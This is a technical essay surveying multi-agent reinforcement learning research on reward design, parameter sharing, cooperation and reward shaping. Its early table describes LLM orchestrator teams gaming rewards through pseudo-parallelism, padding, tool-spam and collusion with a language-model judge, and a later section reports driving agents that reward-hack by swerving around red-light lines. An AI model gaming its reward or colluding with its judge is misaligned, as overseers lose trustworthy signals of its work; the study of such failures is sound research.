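More specific rewards can make it harder for agents to do nothing, but they also give agents more to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026 and catalogues recurring failures. Many of the teams it covers have an orchestrator, an agent that starts other agents (sub-agents) and assigns them work.

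| Failure | Reward that encourages it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Team reward | One sub-agent contributes little but gets equal credit |
| One dominant agent | Team reward | The orchestrator sends nearly all the work to a slightly better sub-agent |
| Pseudo-parallelism | Bonus for working in parallel | The orchestrator starts sub-agents that do nothing useful |
| Communication padding | Scores for individual messages | Agents write more and longer messages |
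| Tool-spam | Reward for successful tool calls | Agents make redundant calls |
| Verifier collusion | Approval by a language-model judge | The judge and the agents drift together until approval means little |

Free-riding gets harder to prevent as teams grow. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports that its Kimi K2.5 system uses up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. A single reward for the final result then has to train all of those steps, so a message that points out a fatal flaw in the plan gets the same credit as routine messages, even though it may decide the outcome.

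Rewarding each agent for its own result doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhang lists laziness as a risk with individual rewards too, along with agents concentrating on the subtasks they can already solve. The last four failures in the table come from rewarding a particular role or action, not from the differences between agents' rewards. For example, a tool-call bonus would encourage pointless calls even if every agent received it.

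Moonshot's reward for the orchestrator shows one way to limit the damage:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The terms reward success at the task, a real gain in speed from parallel work, and sub-agents that finish what they were started for. The last term reduces the incentive to start sub-agents only to appear to work in parallel. The weights on the last two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on task success. If these bonuses disappear too abruptly, the orchestrator may stop delegating altogether, which Zhang calls serial collapse. Moonshot has not published the schedule for reducing the weights.

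The survey reports that researchers have directly measured at least two of the reward-hacking failures, but it gives no rates, so it is better evidence that these failures exist than of how common they are.

### How exploration can undermine cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, individual rewards give each agent an incentive to defect. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) uses a 30 × 30 grid of 900 agents, each of which repeatedly plays the game with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D.

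An agent earns D more in a round by defecting, whatever its neighbour does. But the two players' combined payoff is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so under a team reward every agent should cooperate. All 900 agents follow the same reward rule, but each is tempted to defect because its reward counts only its own payoffs.

One network controls all the agents. For each agent, it takes the last actions of that agent and its four neighbours, and estimates the return from cooperating and from defecting. Agents usually take the action with the higher estimate, but they sometimes explore, and a temperature setting controls how random their choices are. The temperature falls over 95,000 steps of training. Weng and Lee then stopped the learning, fixed the temperature at 0.1 and measured cooperation over 5,000 more steps, averaging over 30 runs. Cooperation fell steadily as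 they increased either D or the amount of exploration early in training.

They tested several ordinary explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs alone | Hold D at 0.25 and vary exploration | Cooperation still fell |
| Unstable learning | Track the estimated returns | The estimates stayed bounded, and the gap between the two actions shrank smoothly |
| Poor tuning | Vary the learning rate, loss function, optimiser and memory size | The collapse persisted |
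| Population size | Use 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents | The decline was nearly the same |
| The grid | Connect the agents in three other ways, with four neighbours on average | Two gave the same decline; the third, with long-range links, had little cooperation at any level of exploration |

Weng and Lee conclude that the shared network is the problem. It has to learn from agents in different situations, and its input doesn't include the stage of training, so four cooperating neighbours can mean different things at different times. They tested this by randomly dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, and separately by adding the temperature and the stage of training to the shared network's input.

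The grouped networks offer weak support. Their tolerance for high D partly recovered at high levels of exploration, whereas the shared network's kept falling. But they cooperated so much less that Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups and below 55% for the shared network. The extra inputs worked better. With both, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased, although one network still controlled all 900 agents. This suggests that missing information did more harm than sharing weights. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no amount of extra information can overcome the limits of a shared network.

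There is another possible explanation that the tests leave open. Cooperating costs an agent D now, and it pays only if it makes the neighbours more likely to cooperate later. A neighbour that switches from defection to cooperation adds 1 + D to the agent's payoff, whichever action the agent takes. Looking one step ahead, with discount factor γ, cooperation pays if it raises the neighbours' probability of cooperating by more than

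D / (γ(1 + D)).

For D = 0.25 and the study's γ of 0.99, this is about 20 percentage points. Suppose a neighbour values cooperation 0.2 above defection if the agent has just cooperated, and 0.2 below it otherwise. At a temperature of 0.1, the neighbour cooperates 88% of the time after the agent cooperates and 12% of the time otherwise, a difference of 76 points. At a temperature of 0.5, the figures are 60% and 40%, a difference of just under 20 points, so cooperating is no longer worthwhile. Exploration makes neighbours respond less to what the agent does, which weakens the incentive to cooperate even when the payoffs stay fixed. A population that has learned to defect while exploration is high may then keep defecting, since an agent that cooperates alone gets a lower payoff.

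### Help that nobody sees

Agents can fail to help each other even when helping would not reduce their own reward. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key has to drop it so that the other can find it.

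If the first agent keeps the key, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. If it drops the key and the other uses it, both get 1.5. Their interests don't conflict once the first door is open, but each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other left it there or nobody has touched it. Malenfant and Richards call such unseen help a hidden gift.

The reward for dropping the key also depends on what the other agent has learned. If the other agent has only a 2% chance of finding and using the key in time, dropping it is worth an average of 0.02 before discounting, compared with 0.5 for opening a door. Dropping the key before using it forfeits the 0.5. Early in training, then, an agent has much more evidence for keeping the key than for dropping it.

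Malenfant and Richards ran each of nine algorithms ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. In every case, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With some algorithms, the agents still learned to open their own doors. With others, including three that combine the agents' value estimates into one, they lost most of the individual reward as well. Malenfant and Richards suspect that noise from the agent without a reward outweighed the other agent's signal in these shared updates.

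They then gave the agents more information. Showing an agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't bring any algorithm they retested above the random level. Showing the agent its own last action helped only with plain policy-gradient training. All the agents had a form of memory, so this input let an agent connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier. Three multi-agent methods, all more elaborate, still failed with the same input, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

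Even the successful agents varied widely between runs. The collective reward depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing, so Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the update to account for this. A version that uses only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results. LOLA, an established method that anticipates how the other agent will learn, reached a similar median success rate but varied more, and it needs access to the other agent's policy. The correction requires the agent to know which part of its reward is collective. Its derivation also assumes an episode that has already succeeded, so the experiments support it better than the proof does.

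Removing either the individual or the collective reward made the policy-gradient agents less successful, so the individual reward is not to blame for making them selfish. It teaches an agent to find and use the key, and the other agent's gift is worthless to an agent that hasn't learned this. The collective reward is hard to learn from because it arrives late and depends on another agent.

### Drivers who expect others to give way

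Self-play driving combines several of these problems, because each car has its own reward and its safety depends on the other cars. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adapted Gigaflow's design to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They kept Gigaflow's random, private reward weights and trained two networks with about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of Gigaflow's size. Their Transformer model scored 29 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93.

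Some of the gap comes from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward for crossing it. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane to get round the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found this trick in about 16% of them. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator doesn't. Neither problem depends on drivers having different rewards, and even a car alone on the road would have the same reason to go round the line.

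The policy's behaviour at junctions depends on other drivers. The reward contained nothing about stop lines, because the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. In 63 test scenes, a car on the main road and another behind a stop line approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would have made them collide. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had learned a way to avoid each other that had little to do with the traffic rules, and it works as long as everyone on the road has learned it.

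This reliance on cooperation causes trouble with other traffic. On CARLA, the policy would pull out to overtake when a car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. In 11% of the 56 failures examined on Waymax, the policy's car moved into another car's lane and was hit from the side or from behind.

The Tartu drivers also show how one agent's reward can harm another. The collision penalty varied from 0 to 1 between cars. In 49% of collisions at least one car had a penalty below 0.1, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. From these figures, a pair with a reckless driver collided about four times as often as a pair without one. The other driver's own penalty made little difference, so wanting to avoid a crash gave limited protection against someone who didn't mind one. (Part of the excess may be an artefact, because cars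 with a penalty of 0.5 or more left the simulation after a crash and the reckless ones could go on to crash again.)

The difference in rewards causes harm here, but giving every driver the same reward can create a different weakness. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with one simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then had it drive one car in 1,000 difficult scenes, where the other cars were controlled either by copies of the policy or by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping to a lane and following the car in front. The policy caused almost no collisions among its copies but about ten times as many among the rule-based cars, and the second rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane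 position, produced an even larger gap between the two rates.

The benchmark's overall scores are less convincing evidence of overfitting. The self-play policy scored 59.5 among its copies and 45.1 among the rule-based cars, a fall of 24%. But a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model, which had never trained with either kind of traffic, fell by 27%, from 20.6 to 15.1. Traffic made up of self-play drivers therefore seems to be easier for any planner. The collision rates are better evidence, especially since the rate stayed near zero among copies and high among rule-based cars even with more training.

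Distelzweig and colleagues think varied rewards are a solution because they fill the training traffic with different kinds of driver, and they credit this variety for Gigaflow's robustness. The Tartu drivers, which also had randomised rewards, suggest that variety isn't enough by itself. The Transformer model trained on only 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Varied rewards in training can thus make a policy more robust, even though some of them produce drivers that are dangerous to others.

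### Why it helps to know what others want

A driver could more easily deal with a reckless neighbour if it knew the neighbour's reward weights. Li, Luo and colleagues study agents that weigh several objectives differently and keep their weights private in *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (AAAI 2026). They ask when such agents can reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium for players who know their own rewards but have only probabilities for everyone else's.

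Li and colleagues state three theorems. The equilibrium concept is "inapplicable" if the weights are random and each agent knows only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed. An equilibrium exists if agents can see one another's weights before acting. One also exists, under the usual technical conditions, if each agent's weights depend continuously on its own private observation.

The negative theorem is too strong as stated, because game theorists developed this kind of equilibrium for players with private rewards and known probabilities. In the charging bay, for example, suppose each robot's need for charge is a number v, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and known only to that robot. A robot that enters alone earns v, a robot that waits earns 0, and if both enter, each loses 1. The robots share one policy of entering when v is above some threshold c.

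The other robot then waits with probability c and enters with probability 1 − c. At the threshold, entering and waiting must be equally good, so

c · c − (1 − c) · 1 = 0,

which gives c ≈ 0.62. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but a poor one. The bay stands empty 38% of the time, and the robots block each other 15% of the time. Their expected total return is only 0.09. Even the best threshold for the total, about 0.79, raises it to just 0.21.

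| What the policy receives | Equilibrium rule | Expected total return |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own need | Enter if the need is above 0.62 | 0.09 |
| The robot's own need and identity | Robot 1 always enters | 0.50 |
| Both robots' needs | The robot with the greater need enters | 0.67 |

An identity label prevents the collisions without revealing either robot's needs to the other. Information about both robots' needs also prevents collisions, and it lets the robot that needs the charge more use the bay. But this information can't simply come from the robots' own reports, since a robot that wanted the bay would gain by exaggerating its need.

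The experiments by Li and colleagues support this weaker conclusion, that private rewards make coordination worse without making equilibrium impossible. They compared agents that knew only their own weights with agents that knew everyone's, in nine simulated environments with ten training runs each. The agents that knew everyone's weights had a higher average return in all nine. In an escort task they averaged 570, compared with 290 for the other agents, but in a task where agents had to spread out over landmarks, the difference was well within the variation between runs.

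A third method did best in all nine environments, averaging 614 in the escort task. During training, its critic, the network that estimates returns, receives every agent's observations, actions and weights, and learns which agents affect one another. After training, each agent acts using only its own observation and weights. Agents may therefore need the others' rewards only while they are learning, which matters for robots or vehicles that cannot communicate. But the method also uses a different critic from the others, so its lead over agents that always see everyone's weights isn't due only to the information the agents have.

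The result also depends on how the agents get their weights. In these experiments, the weights were a fixed function of what each agent observed, so an agent could learn during training which situations go with which preferences. In Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator, the weights are random and unrelated to where a car starts or what it sees, so the cars can't learn such a pattern.

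## When are separate or partly shared policies better?

Separate policies let each agent specialise without interference from the others' updates, but each policy has less experience to learn from. With thirty agents, each step of the simulation gives a shared network thirty examples, but gives each separate network only one. The pendulum experiment by Loussouarn and colleagues showed both effects, depending on how much the phases differed. Separate policies also have to adapt to each other while they learn, which can go wrong even if all the agents have the same reward.

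### When both agents make the same correction

*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two agents with separate policies each choose 0 or 1. Both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose each agent chooses 0 with probability q. If the other agent keeps its policy, choosing 0 earns an average of 2(1 − q) and choosing 1 earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. Choosing 1 is better whenever q is above 0.6. At q = 0.7, for example, choosing 1 earns 1.1 and choosing 0 earns 0.6.

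If only one agent switched to 1, the team would gain. But both agents make the same calculation and both switch, so their reward falls from an average of 0.75 to −1, the worst possible result. If they keep updating this way, they both switch to 0 and earn 0, then both switch back to 1, and never earn 2.

Kuba and colleagues call this the trap of heterogeneity. The trap depends on large updates. If the agents change their probabilities in small steps, any slight difference between them eventually grows until one agent chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. They argue that MAPPO, a popular multi-agent method, falls into the trap when its agents don't share weights. But MAPPO limits how far one update can change a policy, so the example is better evidence that this failure is possible than that it is typical. Separate policies can also gain more here, since the best unlabelled shared policy has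 q = 0.6 and earns only 0.8.

### Updating one agent at a time

The trap disappears if the agents take turns. Once agent 1 switches to 1, agent 2 can see that choosing 0 now earns 2 and choosing 1 earns −1, so it chooses 0 and the team gets the full reward.

Zhong, Kuba and colleagues build two algorithms on this idea, Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) and Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO). In each round, the agents update in a random order, and each one takes the earlier agents' changes into account. The method works because the advantage of a joint action splits into one term per agent:

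A(a₁, a₂) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂).

A₁ is the expected gain from agent 1's action while agent 2 still follows its old policy. A₂ is the further gain from agent 2's action once agent 1's action is known. In the game with q = 0.7, agent 1's switch has an advantage of 1.1 − 0.75 = 0.35, and agent 2's reply has an advantage of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. These add up to 1.25, the team's improvement from 0.75 to 2. The same split works for any number of agents. If every agent finds an action with a positive advantage, the joint action improves on the old policies.

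A new policy also changes which states the agents visit, and the old advantages don't account for this. The full guarantee therefore includes a penalty for changing the policies. If π is the old joint policy and π′ the new one, then

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Σₘ [ Lₘ − C · Dₘ ].

Lₘ is the expected advantage of agent m's new policy, given the updates before it. Dₘ is the largest KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies in any state, and C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)². An agent's bracket is zero if it keeps its old policy, so the bracket's maximum is never negative. The return therefore never falls from one round to the next. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria if every order of updates has some chance of being used.

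The largest divergence is hard to compute, and the penalty is severe because C is nearly 40,000 when γ = 0.99 and advantages go up to 1. HATRPO instead limits the average divergence, while HAPPO removes the incentive for large changes in the probability of any action. A team can also reach an equilibrium without doing well. In the game above, two agents that each choose 0 with probability 0.6 are at a Nash equilibrium but earn only 0.8.

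Taking turns also makes the training signal noisier. After each agent's update, the program reuses the old episodes instead of playing new ones. It weights the advantage by the product of the ratios of new to old action probability for every agent that has already updated. With many agents, this weight can become very large. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) constructs a team game in which the average weight under the new policies is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2 by the time agent m updates, which is more than 300 for the seventeenth agent.

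They found the same problem in a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, each controlling part of the body. The variance of HAPPO's advantage estimates reached about a million for agents late in the order. A random order spreads the noise among the agents but doesn't reduce it. Le and Ta limit the size of the reweighted advantages. In most environments, their versions of the two algorithms beat the other methods they tested.

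### Separate learners with different rewards

The improvement guarantee needs a team reward because all the terms in the sum must refer to the same return. If the rewards differ, one agent's update can increase its own return and reduce another's. Suppose two players are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and then update in turn. The first player gains by defecting, and the second then limits its loss by defecting too. Each update improves the return of the player that makes it, but the two updates together leave both players worse off.

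Treating the sum of the returns as a team reward would restore the guarantee, but only for the sum.

Without such a guarantee, separate learners may never settle. Suppose a chaser and an evader each choose one of two aisles. The chaser earns 1 if they choose the same aisle, and the evader earns 1 if they choose different ones. If they take turns switching to their best replies, they never stop switching. In the only equilibrium, both choose each aisle with probability ½.

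If the learners do settle at a Nash equilibrium, it can be bad for all of them. In the version of the charging bay where blocked robots earn 0, two robots that always enter are at an equilibrium, because neither would earn more by waiting. One robot entering while the other waits is also an equilibrium. Separate networks make both outcomes possible, but robots that start out alike tend to end up in the worse one, where both enter, as the labelled robots did.

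What an agent can learn about these outcomes depends partly on its critic. A team with one reward needs only one estimate of the joint advantage, but agents with different rewards need separate estimates of their returns. MADDPG, a method from 2017, gives each agent i a critic Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which estimates the agent's return from the state and everybody's actions. The agent then adjusts its policy μᵢ, which picks a definite action in each state, to maximise the average of

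Qᵢ(s, μᵢ(s), μ₋ᵢ(s)),

where μ₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. The agents need these critics only during training.

Such a critic can learn that entering the bay earns 1 if the other robot waits and 0 if both enter. A critic given only its own robot's action would have to average the two cases, and the average would shift whenever the other robot's policy changed. The extra information therefore gives the critic a steadier target. But it doesn't change what the agent gains from each action, and in the prisoner's dilemma an accurate critic still assigns a higher value to defection. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues also note that MADDPG's agents don't take each other's latest updates into account, so they can make the same uncoordinated corrections as the agents in the two-choice game.

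### Which rewards call for different behaviour?

Separate policies are worth using only if the agents need to behave differently. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study when this is true for agents with a team reward. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and an outer function combines the scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can get when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

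Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the larger of the agents' two efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores, so each task needs only one agent, but both tasks matter. If each agent takes a different task, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1. If both agents put a share c into one task and 1 − c into the other, the scores are c and 1 − c, so the reward is at most ½. The gain from acting differently is therefore ½. If agents can't split their effort, identical agents leave one task undone and get a reward of 0, so the gain is 1.

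| Task score | Team reward | Gain if agents can split effort | Gain if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest score | ½ | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average score | ½ | ½ |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 0 | ½ |
| Average effort | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | Highest score | 0 | 0 |

When agents can divide their effort among tasks, whether different behaviour helps depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is spread less evenly across agents. If the score never rises, different behaviour brings no gain. Replacing every agent's plan with the average plan would keep each task's total effort the same and spread it more evenly, so no score would fall and neither would the team's reward. If the score always rises when effort is less even, and the team's reward rises with every score, different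 behaviour brings a gain unless the best identical plans all put everything into a single task.

"Identical" here means that the agents divide their effort in the same way, which is a stricter condition than sharing a policy. Two agents with the same unlabelled policy could each pick a task by coin toss and cover both tasks half the time, so the gain of 1 in the table overstates what a shared policy must lose.

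The predictions held when agents had to learn. In a task where agents moved towards goals, separate networks beat a shared one by 0.21 when the reward was the lowest of the largest efforts, and by 0.12 when it was their average. None of the other seven combinations showed a clear gain. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the largest gain again came from rewarding the chasers only when they had caught both escapees.

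In theory, no gain can be below zero, but some measured gains were negative because splitting the experience leaves each network with less to learn from. In a game where eight agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same one of eight tasks, separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than a shared network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Amir and colleagues say that longer training moves such gaps towards zero, because separate networks can learn identical behaviour but take longer to do so.

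The advantage of separate networks also shrinks when a shared network has better information. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in the navigation task a sensor that detects other agents nearby. As they increased its range, agents with shared weights learned to head for different goals, and separate networks no longer had an advantage. When agents need to behave differently, it therefore makes sense to look first at what the policy observes, and to separate the weights only if better inputs don't solve the problem.

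### Sharing within groups

A designer can let similar agents share a network, instead of using one network for all agents or one for each. Selective parameter sharing, which Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2021, sorts the agents into a chosen number of groups and gives each group its own network. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues say its performance depends heavily on the scenario, and that using it well takes prior knowledge of the task and the agents.

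HetDPS, the method of Hu, Pu and colleagues, finds the number of groups itself and revises the groups during training. It relies on the distance measure that accompanies their definitions of heterogeneity. For agents i and j and a function F, such as the reward function, the heterogeneity distance is

dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[ Fᵢ(· | x), Fⱼ(· | x) ] p(x) dx.

Here x is the function's input, which for rewards is the state and the joint action. D measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and p(x) is the probability density of x. HetDPS estimates the average from training data, so it leaves out differences that the agents never encounter, which the yes-or-no definition counts.

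The warehouse shows why the choice of x matters. Suppose every robot picks each aisle half the time. The reward distance between two ordinary robots is then ½, because they take different aisles half the time. For grouping, HetDPS instead compares what Hu, Pu and colleagues call the meta-transition, which covers the next state, next observation and reward that follow from an agent's own state and action. If we consider only the reward part, the distance between two ordinary robots is 0, and the distance between an ordinary robot and the fragile-goods robot is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

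Even this distance doesn't measure whether agents need different policies. If the fourth robot earned 2 for the short aisle and 0 for the long one, the distance would still be ½. The distance also depends on the units of reward. A large distance is a reason to try separate networks, but it doesn't prove that sharing is harmful.

HetDPS trains an extra network to predict each agent's meta-transitions and compares the agents' internal representations in that network. A single reward value could easily have too little influence among a hundred observed quantities, so the program copies it many times. A clustering algorithm then groups the agents. When the groups change, the program matches each new group to the old group it most resembles, so that agents keep most of what they have learned. If a group splits, both parts start with copies of its network's weights, and if groups merge, the program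 combines their networks.

Hu, Pu and colleagues tested the method on a task where 15 or 30 agents of three or five colours have to reach landmarks of their own colour. This is the closest of their tests to giving agents different rewards. The measured distances closely matched the colours, and HetDPS did as well as or better than the other sharing methods. Changing how often HetDPS regrouped the agents had little effect. With 15 agents and three colours, the average reward stayed between −11.2 and −9.5 as the interval varied from 20 to 2,000 updates.

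The tests also included StarCraft battles, where a team of units fights a built-in opponent. In the easier battles, the distances often didn't match the unit types, and in one of them the agents tended towards the same policy. In the harder battles, the distances closely matched the unit types. Identical units also sometimes took on different roles, so a list of agent types isn't always enough to find useful groups. HetDPS was again the best method or close to it, with the same settings for every task.

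The extra measurements in HetDPS take time. It trained at 71% of the speed of a fully shared policy, while entirely separate policies trained at 95%. HetDPS can still be worthwhile when experience is harder to get than computation. But it compares every pair of agents, so the work grows with the square of their number, from 435 pairs for 30 agents to 44,850 for 300.

### Shared layers and personal outputs

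Agents can also share part of a network. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* studies agents that learn in separate environments and share a description of the state, while each has its own output layer, or head. In the theoretical part, each agent estimates the value of a state from d features. The weights for agent k have the form

zᵏ = B ωᵏ,

where the matrix B, with d rows and r columns, is common to all agents and the r numbers in ωᵏ belong to agent k. With 50 agents, 100 features and r = 3, fully separate estimates need 5,000 weights. The shared version needs 300 for B and 150 for the heads. This saves a great deal of experience if the agents' values really do have so much in common.

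In one experiment, six agents each had to learn to balance a pole on a cart, but the controls were reversed in three of the environments, so an action that saved the pole in one environment made it fall in another. No single mapping from observations to actions could work for both groups. Agents with shared layers and personal heads usually learned faster than agents with fully separate networks, and most of them ended with higher rewards than agents that used a uniform policy or learned alone. Features that describe a falling pole are useful in both kinds of environment, and each head can learn which way to push.

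These results come from three random seeds, and the proofs cover only value estimation under a fixed policy. The agents have the same reward function, so the experiments don't test conflicts of interest. They also don't include a shared policy with an identity label, which could represent both ways of pushing. The choice between personal heads and a label therefore depends on how well each one learns, and the mobile-coverage simulation gives some support for separate outputs.

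### Separate roles in language-model teams

Language models allow a similar compromise, because agents can share a large frozen model and train only small sets of extra weights called adapters. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* compares one adapter for all roles with a separate adapter for each type of role. Its 36 training runs cover three workflows, three sizes of Qwen3, two subjects (mathematics and programming), and both adapter setups. Every role receives the same reward, which depends only on the final answer, so the study examines differences in role without differences in reward.

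In the Eval-Opt workflow, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator can send it back for revision. In Voting, three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer produces the final answer. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved at each run's best checkpoint within 300 steps. The last column compares the two policies at the last step where both were tested.

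| Workflow and model size (billions of parameters) | Separate adapters, best | Shared adapter, best | Separate minus shared, last common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt, 0.6 | 39.5 | 29.5 | +8.6 |
| Eval-Opt, 1.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | +2.0 |
| Eval-Opt, 4 | 75.2 | 65.8 | +7.8 |
| Voting, 0.6 | 28.5 | 28.3 | −2.3 |
| Voting, 1.7 | 50.9 | 46.5 | −5.8 |
| Voting, 4 | 68.1 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| Orch-Workers, 0.6 | 36.0 | 31.6 | +1.1 |
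| Orch-Workers, 1.7 | 55.5 | 52.3 | −1.6 |
| Orch-Workers, 4 | 67.9 | 69.6 | −9.1 |

At their best, separate adapters led by about five points on average. By the last common test, the average difference was close to zero because several runs with separate adapters had got worse. With the four-billion-parameter model, for example, Voting fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. The advantage of separate adapters in this study therefore depends heavily on stopping training at the right time. In programming, separate adapters led by only 1.5 points on average at their best, and the largest difference favoured sharing.

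The shared adapter learned more slowly partly because of how the loss is weighted. Training averages the loss over the tokens (pieces of text) in each output, so a short verdict counts as much as a long solution. If a voter writes 3,000 tokens and the aggregator writes 300, each of the aggregator's tokens has ten times the weight. In mathematics, the roles that decide the final answer accounted for well over their proportional share of the gradient, and the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. In programming, where output lengths were more similar, the shares were nearly even.

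An additional run of Voting with the 1.7-billion-parameter model weighted each role's loss by its average output length. With this weighting, the shared adapter took 136 steps to make 90% of the gain common to both versions, compared with 281 steps without it. Its best accuracy was within noise of the separate adapters' best, but its accuracy later declined too. Much of the apparent benefit of separate adapters in this workflow came from how the program divided the gradient.

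Another training setting contributed to the decline. The three voters share an adapter even when other roles have their own, and the program updated that adapter three times for every update to the aggregator's. The voters' outputs became more random and hit the length limit more often. When the three updates were combined into one, learning was just as fast and no decline appeared before the test ended. The extra updates can't explain every case, since one Eval-Opt run declined without any parallel roles.

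Eval-Opt had the most to gain from specialisation. With separate adapters, its evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and its generator learned to complete them on the next turn. In mathematics, it was the only workflow to beat a model that was trained alone and then used in every role. Its lead was 3.3 points at the largest model size. For Voting and Orch-Workers, using the model trained alone matched or beat training the roles together. Eval-Opt's lead came largely from having more room to write. When the model trained alone was allowed a single answer three times as long, it scored 76.3%, compared with 75.2% for Eval-Opt.

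Each of the 36 runs used one random seed, so the study can't show how much the results would vary if repeated. In the study, differences of less than about two points count as ties, and each run's best checkpoint was chosen using the same problems used to score it. Eval-Opt's gains of seven to ten points in mathematics are harder to attribute to chance than the small differences elsewhere, but they also come from one run per condition.

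## Which changes to an agent's reward help it learn without changing its goal?

An agent that rarely receives a reward learns slowly, whether or not it has its own network. A warehouse robot that earns 1 only on reaching a distant charging bay may wander for thousands of episodes before it first gets there. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The robot may instead learn to collect these smaller rewards without ever reaching the bay. If every step towards the bay earns a bonus, the robot can collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by charging.

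### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus without this problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, for instance a higher number closer to the bay. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step towards the bay earns a bonus, and a step back takes it away again. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

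[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the differences between their returns stay the same.

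This holds even if Φ is a bad guide to the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Same equilibria, different outcome

With several agents, each can have its own potential Φᵢ. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem, and shaping changes all its returns by −Φᵢ(s₀), so its best responses stay the same. This is true of every agent, so the set of Nash equilibria doesn't change either. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved this for any number of shaped agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it for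 players with different rewards and showed that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every game.

However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game in which two agents receive the same reward. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, where each agent gets a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent chooses a or b, and both get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

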